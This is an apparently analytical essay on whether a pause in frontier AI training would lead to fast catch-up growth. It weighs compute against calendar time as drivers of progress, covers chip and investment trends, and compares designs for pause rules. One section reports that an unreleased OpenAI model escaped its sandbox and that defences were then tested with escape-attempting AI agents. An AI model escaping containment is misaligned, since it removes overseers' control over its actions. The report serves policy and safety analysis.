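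The wartime study is also limited by what it counts as "time". The constant in its equation stands for every improvement that didn't come from making the product in question, such as ideas borrowed from other industries, better institutions and perhaps military research, for which Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures by product. Those improvements took work, which other people kept doing whatever happened to the production of one armoured car. If an AI pause also stopped the equivalent work in AI, the progress that the equation attributes to time would stop as well. The study therefore measures how much cost reduction came from outside a product's own production line, but not how much AI progress comes from outside the activities that a pause would halt.

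### A search for catch-up growth

A more direct approach is to look for technologies that did stop and see whether they caught up. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts tried this in December 2023, in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. He examined several hundred graphs from two sources. One was a set of 21 case studies that AI Impacts had assembled while searching for sudden jumps in technology. The other was the Performance Curve Database, which Nagy and colleagues had also used and which had since grown to 135 entries.

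He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend line. Where he found that pattern, he also required that something outside the technology had caused the pause, because a pause that comes from running out of ideas is weak evidence about the effects of a ban. He further required that better inputs developed in the meantime, such as engines or materials, had driven the recovery.

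His answer to the title's question was "No". Bandwidth in optical cables had almost exactly the right shape, but the technology itself caused the pause, because moving to the next generation took three simultaneous design changes and most earlier moves had needed one. Many other series paused and then grew at the old rate or slower.

Only the land speed record came close to returning to its pre-war trend. Record attempts stopped in 1939 because of the war, but engineers kept developing engines, including jet engines for aircraft. Jet engines became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite reach the trend line before another pause. Heninger adds that few people put much money into land speed records, and that with more at stake someone might have fitted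 a jet engine sooner.

Heninger concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one. According to one reply on the AI Impacts blog, his comparison with other technologies is flawed because they mostly depended on research into the technology itself, which a pause stops. AI's bottleneck might instead be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause.

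If the reply is right, the land speed record is a better guide to AI than all of Heninger's other graphs combined, because the record was also limited by engines, an input that kept improving without racing cars. But the reply says only that compute "might" be the bottleneck. Heninger also notes that racing cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, whereas AI is one of the main markets for the chips it runs on, so an AI pause could slow the improvement of those chips.

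The growth rates of ordinary technologies also weaken Heninger's case. In the cumulative-inputs model, the effect of a halt fades quickly only if inputs grow quickly. If they grew at the pace of the wider economy, most of a one-year delay would remain five years later, which would not look like catching up on a noisy graph. Under either model, we should therefore expect few examples of catching up among slow-growing technologies, and their scarcity is evidence about AI only to the extent that the growth of AI's inputs would slow too.

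### An interruption that would separate the models

Lafond and colleagues could separate the two laws because the war, an outside event, broke the link between production and the date. For AI, the equivalent would be an interruption that stops one input and leaves the others running. If all the inputs stopped at once, a late arrival would show that at least one of them mattered, but not which.

A country whose laboratories lost access to advanced chips but kept their researchers would test how much progress depends on compute. A ban on training runs above a certain size, with chip deliveries and small experiments continuing, would test what the largest runs contribute. If a laboratory lost most of its staff but kept its data centres, the delay would show how much progress depends on people. In each case, the loss or ban must not itself result from a change in the pace of progress. If investors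 leave because progress has already slowed, for example, the problem of reverse causation returns.

The delay from a local interruption would also understate the effect of a worldwide pause. Laboratories elsewhere carry on, and the one that stopped can copy what they publish or learn from using their models, so it would catch up faster than a whole industry could after a general halt.

The test would also need evidence from the first year or so after the restart, collected by people who had recorded which inputs kept growing during the halt. If inputs grow fast throughout a one-year halt, the two models' predictions differ by months for milestones due soon after the restart, but by only about two weeks for those due a few years later, a gap too small to detect from release dates.

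## Has AI capability followed compute or the date?

Years of steady growth can't show whether compute or the date drove AI capability, so periods when growth stopped being steady are more useful evidence. Progress has sped up since 2024, and OpenAI improved its models while probably using less compute on a single training run. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also halted some of their training for a few weeks.

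### Progress plotted against the date

From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon at 50 per cent success, measured mostly on software tasks, doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's figures on 20 November and warned that progress is getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the main numbers, crediting The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

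Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, put the horizon at a little over two hours in August 2025, which allows a rough check. Going from two hours to a 40-hour week in 15 months means doubling about every three and a half months. Some of the speed-up may come from changes to the test, since METR (2026) added tasks in January and the November update added much longer ones. Faisal also reports that models still fall short of people on open-ended work requiring judgement.

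The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale that puts GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through a problem before answering, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions to practice problems. Models without this training gained only 6 points a year. In another analysis, Epoch AI finds that growth in the index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, and growth in METR's series by 40 per cent in October 2024.

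Time passes at a constant rate, so a change in the pace of progress must have some other cause. Supporters of the calendar-time model can reply that the causes the date stands in for may speed up. But then nobody can know in advance which trend line a paused industry would return to. In August 2025, a forecaster extending the seven-month trend would have expected a horizon of about nine hours in November 2026, less than a quarter of what METR found.

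### Why compute growth might set the pace

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, makes the most explicit case that compute determines the pace of AI progress. It starts from two simplified trends. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons grew at a constant rate, and so did the compute developers used for research and training. For the compute trend, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's spending from its tax filings and Epoch's data, then converted dollars into FLOP, partly by guessing which chips the company used and what it paid for them.

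They assume that the time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute, AC, where A is the efficiency of methods and C is training compute:

Y = F(AC)

F can be any smooth function. If growth means the rate of exponential growth, it follows that

growth of Y = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

where s is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. They also assume Jones's law with experimental compute, E, as the only input, so A grows at L/b times the rate of E once growth has settled, which they think takes months at current rates. Finally, suppose that training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's compute for research and development (R&D). C and E then grow at the same rate as the total:

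growth of Y = s × (1 + L/b) × growth of R&D compute

The growth rates on both sides are constant by the two stylized facts, so s must be constant too. If s stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Adding researchers as a second input changes this result little. If OpenAI kept expanding its staff 1.6-fold a year, halving compute's growth rate would cut the horizon's growth rate by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

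For a one-year pause, the equation gives the same long-run delays as the cumulative-inputs model: a full year if compute stops growing and none if it keeps growing. But the causal claim comes from the assumptions, not the two steady trends.

### A test on two model families

One part of the argument can be tested without using a trend over time. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families each include several sizes of model trained with much the same methods. The models in a family came out at about the same time, so the date can't explain why the larger ones do better. If s is constant, plotting the horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line.

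Whitfill and colleagues gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, then fitted one shared slope to 30 data points. The slope explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation. They measured the Llama horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the others from benchmark scores.

The points flattened out at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same training result. R² rose to 0.949, and the slope implies that ten times as much compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

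This is good evidence that compute matters at any given date, but it leaves much of the trend unexplained. With methods frozen and training compute growing fivefold a year, the horizon would double only about every 11 months. Better methods must have supplied the rest, and comparing models built with the same methods can't show where the improvements came from. A freeze on compute would delay them if they came from experiments that needed ever more compute, but would affect them less if they came from researchers' ideas.

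How fast methods improve is also uncertain. The paper's estimate of 3.5-fold a year has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold. Epoch AI compared frontier models' scores with their training compute and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

Whitfill and colleagues don't consider their test decisive. They had only two model families, and the data still show possible signs of diminishing returns. They note that any other theory with a constant s would also pass. Their model assumes that compute is the only limit on research, which rules out a software-only singularity, where AI systems do so much of the research that progress keeps accelerating without more compute.

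### A forecast for 2033

Whitfill and colleagues forecast that models would reach a month-long task horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They based this on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. At 80 per cent reliability, the month-long horizon comes seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer because models reach a given horizon later at 80 per cent than at 50, so more of the progress falls in the years of slow growth. Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen the delays, and a week-long horizon at 50 per cent reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

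On the old trend, models would have reached that week-long horizon around 2028, a little over a year before the month-long one. The forecast slowdown would delay it to about 2030, but METR's update already puts models at about a week in 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown in compute begins. The forecast of 2033 for a month-long horizon therefore looks far too late, but its central claim that slower compute growth would slow progress remains untested.

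The speed-up itself is a bigger problem for the equation. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year and L/b is 0.95, the value the paper gives for OpenAI, experimental compute would have to grow more than a hundredfold a year to cut the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6. The supply of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Either the relation between compute and the horizon has changed since 2025, or the model leaves out an input that has grown quickly.

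AI's own contribution to research is the obvious candidate. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying it at Anthropic, with access to data on training compute and unreleased models. They found that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

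Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, and that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers. Outsiders can't easily check the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

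The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Looking only at released models, he notes, someone could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that benchmark trends carry over to ordinary work. He argues that in OpenAI's own data on real research tasks, the horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

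In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI helped but disputes the 80 per cent. He uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45, with AI's work counted as labour. If AI quadruples the effective labour force and nothing else changes, progress is about 2.1 times as fast. But a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and if compute also quadruples, progress is four times as fast. Allowing for that extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

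The argument matters for a pause because a halt would affect the two inputs differently. Developers could still use existing models for whatever research the rule allowed, but the help those models gave would stop improving. Compute could keep growing unless the rule also covered chips. Under either explanation, the past year's pace came from inputs that a strict enough rule could hold back, so neither supports the idea that progress returns to its trend no matter what the rule stops.

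### GPT-5 and the size of a training run

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not published the figures. If the size of the largest training run determined the pace of progress, GPT-5 should have fallen behind the trend. The table compares scores from Epoch AI with a straight line that starts at o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, and rises 14 points a year.

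| Model | Released | Score | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 143.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 149.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 161.0 |

GPT-5 is on the line, while GPT-4.5, which probably took more compute, is 5.5 points below the line, or nearly five months behind. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and it also scored lower than o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. Bengio and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that reasoning models had improved largely without larger training runs, and that their gains were most striking where answers are easy to verify.

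This is strong evidence against the size of a single run as the driver of progress, but not against compute in general. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's total R&D compute kept growing at roughly its old rate up to 2025. In one calculation, they assume that training takes only a tenth of that total, following an estimate by Epoch's Josh You. A company can therefore use less compute for one run and still use more for research overall. The figure for GPT-5's final run would not include the compute used to develop its better training methods.

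Someone who favours the calendar-time model could argue that GPT-5 stayed on schedule because developers switch to another input whenever one falls short. They could plausibly do this under a rule that only caps the size of training runs, since they could still run experiments and smaller training runs. A halt that also covered reinforcement learning and experiments would leave them far less to switch to. GPT-5 is also only one case, and it came soon after developers had discovered a new way to use compute. They can't count on finding another whenever a rule blocks the old one.

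### The company halts of 2026

The closest thing so far to an experiment came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused training in its higher-risk environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks.

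OpenAI stopped again in September after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause the company strengthened its defences, had teams of AI agents try to break out of them, and fixed the flaws the agents found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

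The September halt left no gap in the release calendar. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, while it had suspended training of its frontier models. It had presumably finished training these models before the halt. A short halt would therefore be more likely to affect models due some months later.

OpenAI did delay Astra, its most capable line. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped it over safety problems. According to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, two to seven weeks later than planned. That delay is longer than the 11-day halt, but the safety problems alone could account for it. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that OpenAI measured GPT-6.2 Astra at 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work,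 at less than a third of the cost per task. Without a score for the abandoned model, nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI's progress slowed.

Anthropic's pause is no easier to interpret, because work on its most capable models evidently continued outside the paused environments. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which also records three Gemini 4 models from Google and one new model from Alibaba between 10 and 18 November.

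Even a clean halt of 11 days would be too short to tell the two models of progress apart, because their predictions differ by at most 11 days if work then returns to its normal pace. At 14 points a year, 11 days of progress adds 0.4 points to Epoch's index. The 90 per cent confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range of 6.5 points, or more than five months of progress.

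The halts were also partial, and the companies chose when to start and end them. Data centre construction continued. OpenAI's researchers could still study their results, and some moved to safety work that the company needed before it could resume. When training restarted, internet access was blocked, which might slow research for much longer than the halt did. An outsider looking at release dates can't separate that effect from the lost 11 days.

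Rivals make it harder still to apply these cases to a general pause. The top score on Epoch's index has moved between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic since late 2025, so a halt at one company need not slow the frontier. The halted company can also learn from its rivals, and it has a strong incentive to resume quickly before its customers leave. In a general pause, it would have no active competitor to learn from or lose customers to. Investors might also question whether to keep funding data centres that nobody could use for frontier training, but they would have little reason to do so during an 11-day halt at one company.

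## Do compute and money go on growing during a pause?

OpenAI stopped part of its frontier training twice between July and October 2026, and the biggest builders of data centres hardly changed their spending plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Most of that money goes on chips and server sites. In July the four companies expected to spend $720–745 billion in 2026. By the end of October they expected to spend $720–740 billion, and had just spent over $210 billion in a quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The cut came from Microsoft, whose suppliers delivered capacity late.

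Halts of two weeks and 11 days are a weak test, since few companies would cancel a data centre over them. A longer halt could reduce spending, which would lower k, the share of the inputs' normal growth that continues. With a lower k, more of the delay lasts.

The essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, drafted in August 2023, argues for a low k, predicting that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that advances capability: chip research, chip production, data-centre tools and staff. Several people replied that frontier laboratories are only some of the customers for AI chips. They also expected demand for existing models to keep rising, and thought that supply grows about as fast as factories physically allow.

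### Chips installed and on order

A halt in training doesn't remove chips from data centres. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the chips in operation, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest served cloud customers, smaller AI companies, image generators, biology research and social media recommendation systems. The leading laboratories also use many of their chips to answer customers' requests, so a halt in frontier training would directly affect only a minority of the world's AI compute.

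The AI laboratories account for a larger share of the growth in compute than of the total. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. The hourly price of renting an AI chip has risen 30 per cent this year, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. If the two companies' compute keeps growing a third faster than everyone else's, their combined share would double in two and a half years, and a halt in 2029 would then hurt chip makers more than one in 2026.

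Epoch AI estimates in its analysis of lead times that large chip orders take roughly half a year to arrive, so nearly every chip delivered during a six-month halt would have been ordered before it began. Computing power sold per quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the installed stock grew at the same pace, it would be 58 per cent larger after six months.

Buyers could cancel, but they have already signed large contracts. At the end of September, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases not yet begun and other obligations, according to *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

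### Data centres and power

Data centres, power plants and chip factories take longer to build than chips. Epoch AI puts the lead time at one to two years for a data centre costing $3 billion, two to three years for a very large power plant, about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory, and four to five years for a new one. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives an average of 2.1 years for data centres that draw a gigawatt. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of the largest site today.

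A two-year halt starting now would therefore end at about the time gigawatt sites already under construction open. It would substantially reduce capacity by the restart only if builders abandoned half-finished sites. With a five-year halt, builders would make almost all their decisions after it began, including whether to build new chip factories.

Construction lead times keep compute growing early in a halt but slow the recovery afterward. If companies started no new sites in the second year of a two-year halt, the shortfall would appear in the third and fourth years. Developers would have plenty of compute when training resumed, but too few sites under construction to sustain its growth.

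Construction may slow even without a pause. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, when it plans to pay for growth from its own income. Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in compute to add about a year to lead times, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. That analysis uses figures up to mid-2025, and the slowdown has not yet happened. OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

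### Would a billion dollars buy 64 times as much compute?

One reply to the overhang essay considers a three-year pause during which Nvidia releases three new generations of graphics card. The RTX 4090 runs AI models four times as fast as the 3090. If each new generation were also four times as fast as the last, a billion dollars would buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much compute at the end of the pause as at the start.

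Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year, after inflation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At 49 per cent a year, a dollar would buy 3.3 times as much compute after three years, and a 64-fold gain would take more than ten years. At the top of the interval, the three-year gain would be 4.6 times.

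Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as powerful as the P100, launched in 2016, but costs 5.5 times as much. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold over this longer period of nine years, again 49 per cent a year. The reply's errors are assuming a fourfold improvement every year and leaving out the rising price of data-centre chips.

Epoch AI's figures use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, but chips can improve faster than that at particular tasks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If that extra gain of about 1.8 times were added to the price trend every year, a billion dollars would buy about 18 times as much after three years. The gain applies to running models, and training may benefit less.

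The reply then multiplies by another 64 for better methods and by 8 for larger budgets, which makes the first big run after the pause about 32,000 times larger. Using the measured 3.3 for hardware, 43 for methods that improve 3.5-fold a year, and the same 8 for budgets gives about 1,100. Without a pause, effective compute would have grown 17.5-fold a year, or about 5,400-fold in total. Developers would therefore restart about six months behind even if methods kept improving at their old rate and budgets doubled every year.

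Hardware would keep improving during a halt, at least for a while. The gains come in spurts because each new generation of chips takes time to replace the last. Price-performance rose only about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Hardware might therefore improve very little or a lot during a six-month halt. During a two-year halt, most chips sold would be ones that engineers were already designing when it began.

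Over five years, chip makers would have time to respond to weaker demand. The overhang essay cites the 2023 chip shortage as a sign that they are cautious even in a boom, and argues that Nvidia probably wouldn't plan without regard to its largest customers. One critic responds that existing commitments would delay cuts in chip research by a few years, and that robotics and other uses would need hardware anyway. Weaker demand could also make chips cheaper, since Nvidia's margins are high enough that it could cut prices and still make money. A billion dollars would then buy more compute than the trend implies.

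The compute used to train frontier models has grown 5-fold a year, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing from better chips accounts for about a quarter of the growth in compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

### Revenue from existing models

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), from a German investor site, reports that Google's cloud revenue grew by 103 per cent in the year to the third quarter and that Amazon's cloud division more than doubled its order backlog to $578 billion.

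Most of those customers would keep paying during a halt. Many businesses are still learning to use the models they have, and the rise in rental prices suggests that customers want more compute than suppliers can deliver. If developers moved chips from training to serving customers, sales might grow faster for the first six months.

But revenue grew so fast partly because models got better. Epoch AI reports that demand for coding and for agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, grew explosively this year, and earlier models were much worse at both. With a frozen model, growth would have to come from new users and new uses, and it would slow as those ran out. The 2026 figures don't show how long that would take, because developers kept releasing better models throughout.

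Falling prices also make it harder to keep up revenue. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls about five- to tenfold a year. If prices kept falling that fast during a pause, customers would have to buy five to ten times as much each year to keep revenue level. Some of the fall comes from new, smaller models that match older large ones, so a rule that stopped all training would slow it.

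Competition would also reduce what the leading companies earn. In a proposal for US rules, the AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would catch up with a halted US frontier in about a year. Two years into an American halt, OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to charge a premium for models that others could match. Even under a worldwide rule, companies below the frontier might be free to catch up with it.

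Who earns the money matters less for the stock of compute. A cloud company can rent its chips to the makers of cheap models as easily as to OpenAI. After five years, AI could be a larger business with lower margins, and its revenue could still be paying for chips. In that case, compute would be plentiful when the pause ended, but the leading laboratories would have less money to rent it.

### Investors and lenders

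The companies that buy most of the chips now spend more cash than they take in. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, in the third quarter of 2025. A year later the figure was minus $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. The four largest builders lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results, though slower growth in Google's search business also worried investors.

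Companies borrow to cover the difference. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027. Bank of America thinks the largest cloud companies' capital spending could reach $1.163 trillion that year. Lenders and shareholders therefore have a lot of influence over whether compute keeps growing, and they care about both what AI earns now and what it will earn in the 2030s.

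Epoch AI argues that investors scale up compute in stages because the returns on a thousandfold increase are too uncertain to fund it all at once. They pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait for developers to sell the resulting models, and then decide on the next stage. A halt interrupts this process wherever the next stage depends on a better model. Investors could still see what existing models earn and pay for data centres to serve them, but they would have no results to justify a cluster meant for a much larger training run.

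Their response would depend on how long they expected the halt to last. If it had a fixed end date a year away, a company that stopped building would restart behind its rivals, so most would probably carry on. An open-ended halt would give lenders more reason to wait. A pause that governments kept extending by six months at a time might therefore reduce investment less than one they announced as lasting five years.

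### How much growth would continue

According to Epoch AI's trends, computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.49-fold, so spending must be growing by about 68 per cent a year. The table gives a rough estimate of k for different responses by buyers, assuming that the installed stock was also growing 2.5-fold a year before the halt and that no chips wear out.

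| Spending on chips during the halt | 6 months | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 68 per cent a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stays at its level on the first day | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Halves on the first day | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even with flat spending, the stock would be 3.8 times as large after two years, compared with 6.3 times with normal growth. Epoch AI similarly says that in a slowdown without a pause, flat spending can keep adding to the stock for years.

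The signed orders and half-built sites make a sudden halving unlikely. For a six-month halt, k is probably close to 1. For two years, 0.7 to 0.9 seems plausible, since spending would take time to level off. Any figure for five years is mostly guesswork, but 0.5 to 0.7 seems more likely than anything near 1, since companies would by then have had time to revise their budgets and cancel factories.

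These figures describe the day of the restart, and the gap can widen afterwards. After two years of flat spending, the stock of chips would be about six and a half months behind its old path. If spending then resumed its old rate of growth from that lower level, the gap would grow to more than 13 months, because each year's chip purchases would be that far behind their old path. To close it, companies would have to increase spending faster than before, and factories and power supplies would limit how fast they could.

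How fast compute and spending would grow without a pause is also uncertain. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that the leading laboratories' compute can keep growing fourfold a year once their share of the world's chips stops rising, unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. If compute growth would have slowed anyway, a pause would prevent less of it. But slower growth also means that the research skipped during the pause takes longer to become a small share of the total.

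### What different rules stop

Different kinds of training pause would affect these inputs differently. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the US government and suggests introducing them mostly in order, starting with the easiest.

The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. One way to enforce it is to require companies to use their compute only for external inference, meaning running existing models for customers, and to leave any other chips idle. The group treats this as a stopgap.

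The second option lets training resume on a small share of the chips. Companies might have to use 70 per cent of their compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5 per cent for capability work. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as using another 5 per cent of compute for capability work. Fixed shares allow more capability work as compute grows. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the combined 10 per cent would equal a company's entire present compute after about two and a half years.

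Instead of these shares, the government could restrict which models companies use in AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The last option is to cap each company's risk, as estimated by independent assessors. Neither option would stop companies from buying chips or selling to customers.

The table compares the strictest of these options with other rules that people have proposed.

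| Rule | Stops at once | May slow later | Keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training run | Runs above the cap | Spending on the very largest sites | Chips, revenue, smaller runs and experiments |
| All compute on customer inference | All training and experiments | Revenue growth, then chip orders | Chips on order, sites under construction, sales of existing models |
| Ban on capability research | Work on better models at any scale | Revenue growth, then chip orders | Chips on order, sales of existing models, safety research |
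| Limit on chip production | Chip output above the limit | Data centres, cloud sales, larger training runs | Research and training on existing chips |

The inference rule strictly limits training but lets compute and money grow. It moves chips to paying customers while compute is scarce, and their payments help buy more chips. Developers would restart with far more compute than they stopped with, unless the halt lasted long enough for investors to lose interest. The AI Futures Project calls such unused capacity "dry tinder" and worries that it could make progress very fast when an international agreement collapses. Its AI 2040 scenario includes a plan to destroy compute for this reason.

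A ban on capability research would cover work that needs few chips, including some of the work researchers could otherwise learn from during a halt. But it would be harder to enforce, because auditors can check whether a chip is serving customers, while the AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably tell safety research from capability research.

The group names two loopholes in the inference rule. First, companies could generate training data before the pause, store it, and train on it as soon as the rule allows. This could save considerable time at the restart, because reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to produce attempts at practice problems. The more notice companies had, the more they could store. Second, during the pause they could have an outside firm generate data or keep records of customers' sessions. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies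 agree not to buy data generated by outside AI systems, and not to train on such data or on customers' sessions.

Staff would also go on making inference cheaper during a pause. The same chips could then run more copies of a model when training resumed, to generate practice data or help with research. This gain wouldn't show up in any count of chips. Stopping it would mean forbidding engineers to cut the cost of serving customers, which would be expensive for the companies and hard to check.

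Only a limit on chip production would directly slow the growth of compute, and it would have to be tight. Even if factories produced no more computing power each year than they do now, the installed stock would still grow about 2.8-fold in two years.

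## How much can be learned without training the next frontier model?

Chips would probably keep arriving during a pause of a year or two, but developers also have to know how to use them. They can learn some of this from theory and small experiments, but the rest only from training the largest models, which a pause forbids. The more researchers can learn without training the next frontier model, the smaller the gap in their knowledge when the pause ends.

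Growth kept (k) works for ideas much as it does for chips. If methods normally become 3.5 times as efficient in a year and k is one half, they still become about 1.9 times as efficient during a year's pause. The value of k depends heavily on what the pause forbids. A training cap forbids only runs larger than the largest so far, while a research ban forbids work on more capable models at any scale.

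### Compute behind published innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers needed to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, he added up the compute of the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

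Many of the innovations took very little compute. The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models. Its inventors trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight chips and used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of a 10^27 FLOP training run. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers only had to check the speed.

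Barnett then calculated that researchers could still have found about half of the innovations if they had been limited to the total compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. But among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, which is still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025. A cap set at the size of today's largest runs would leave room for most experiments of this kind.

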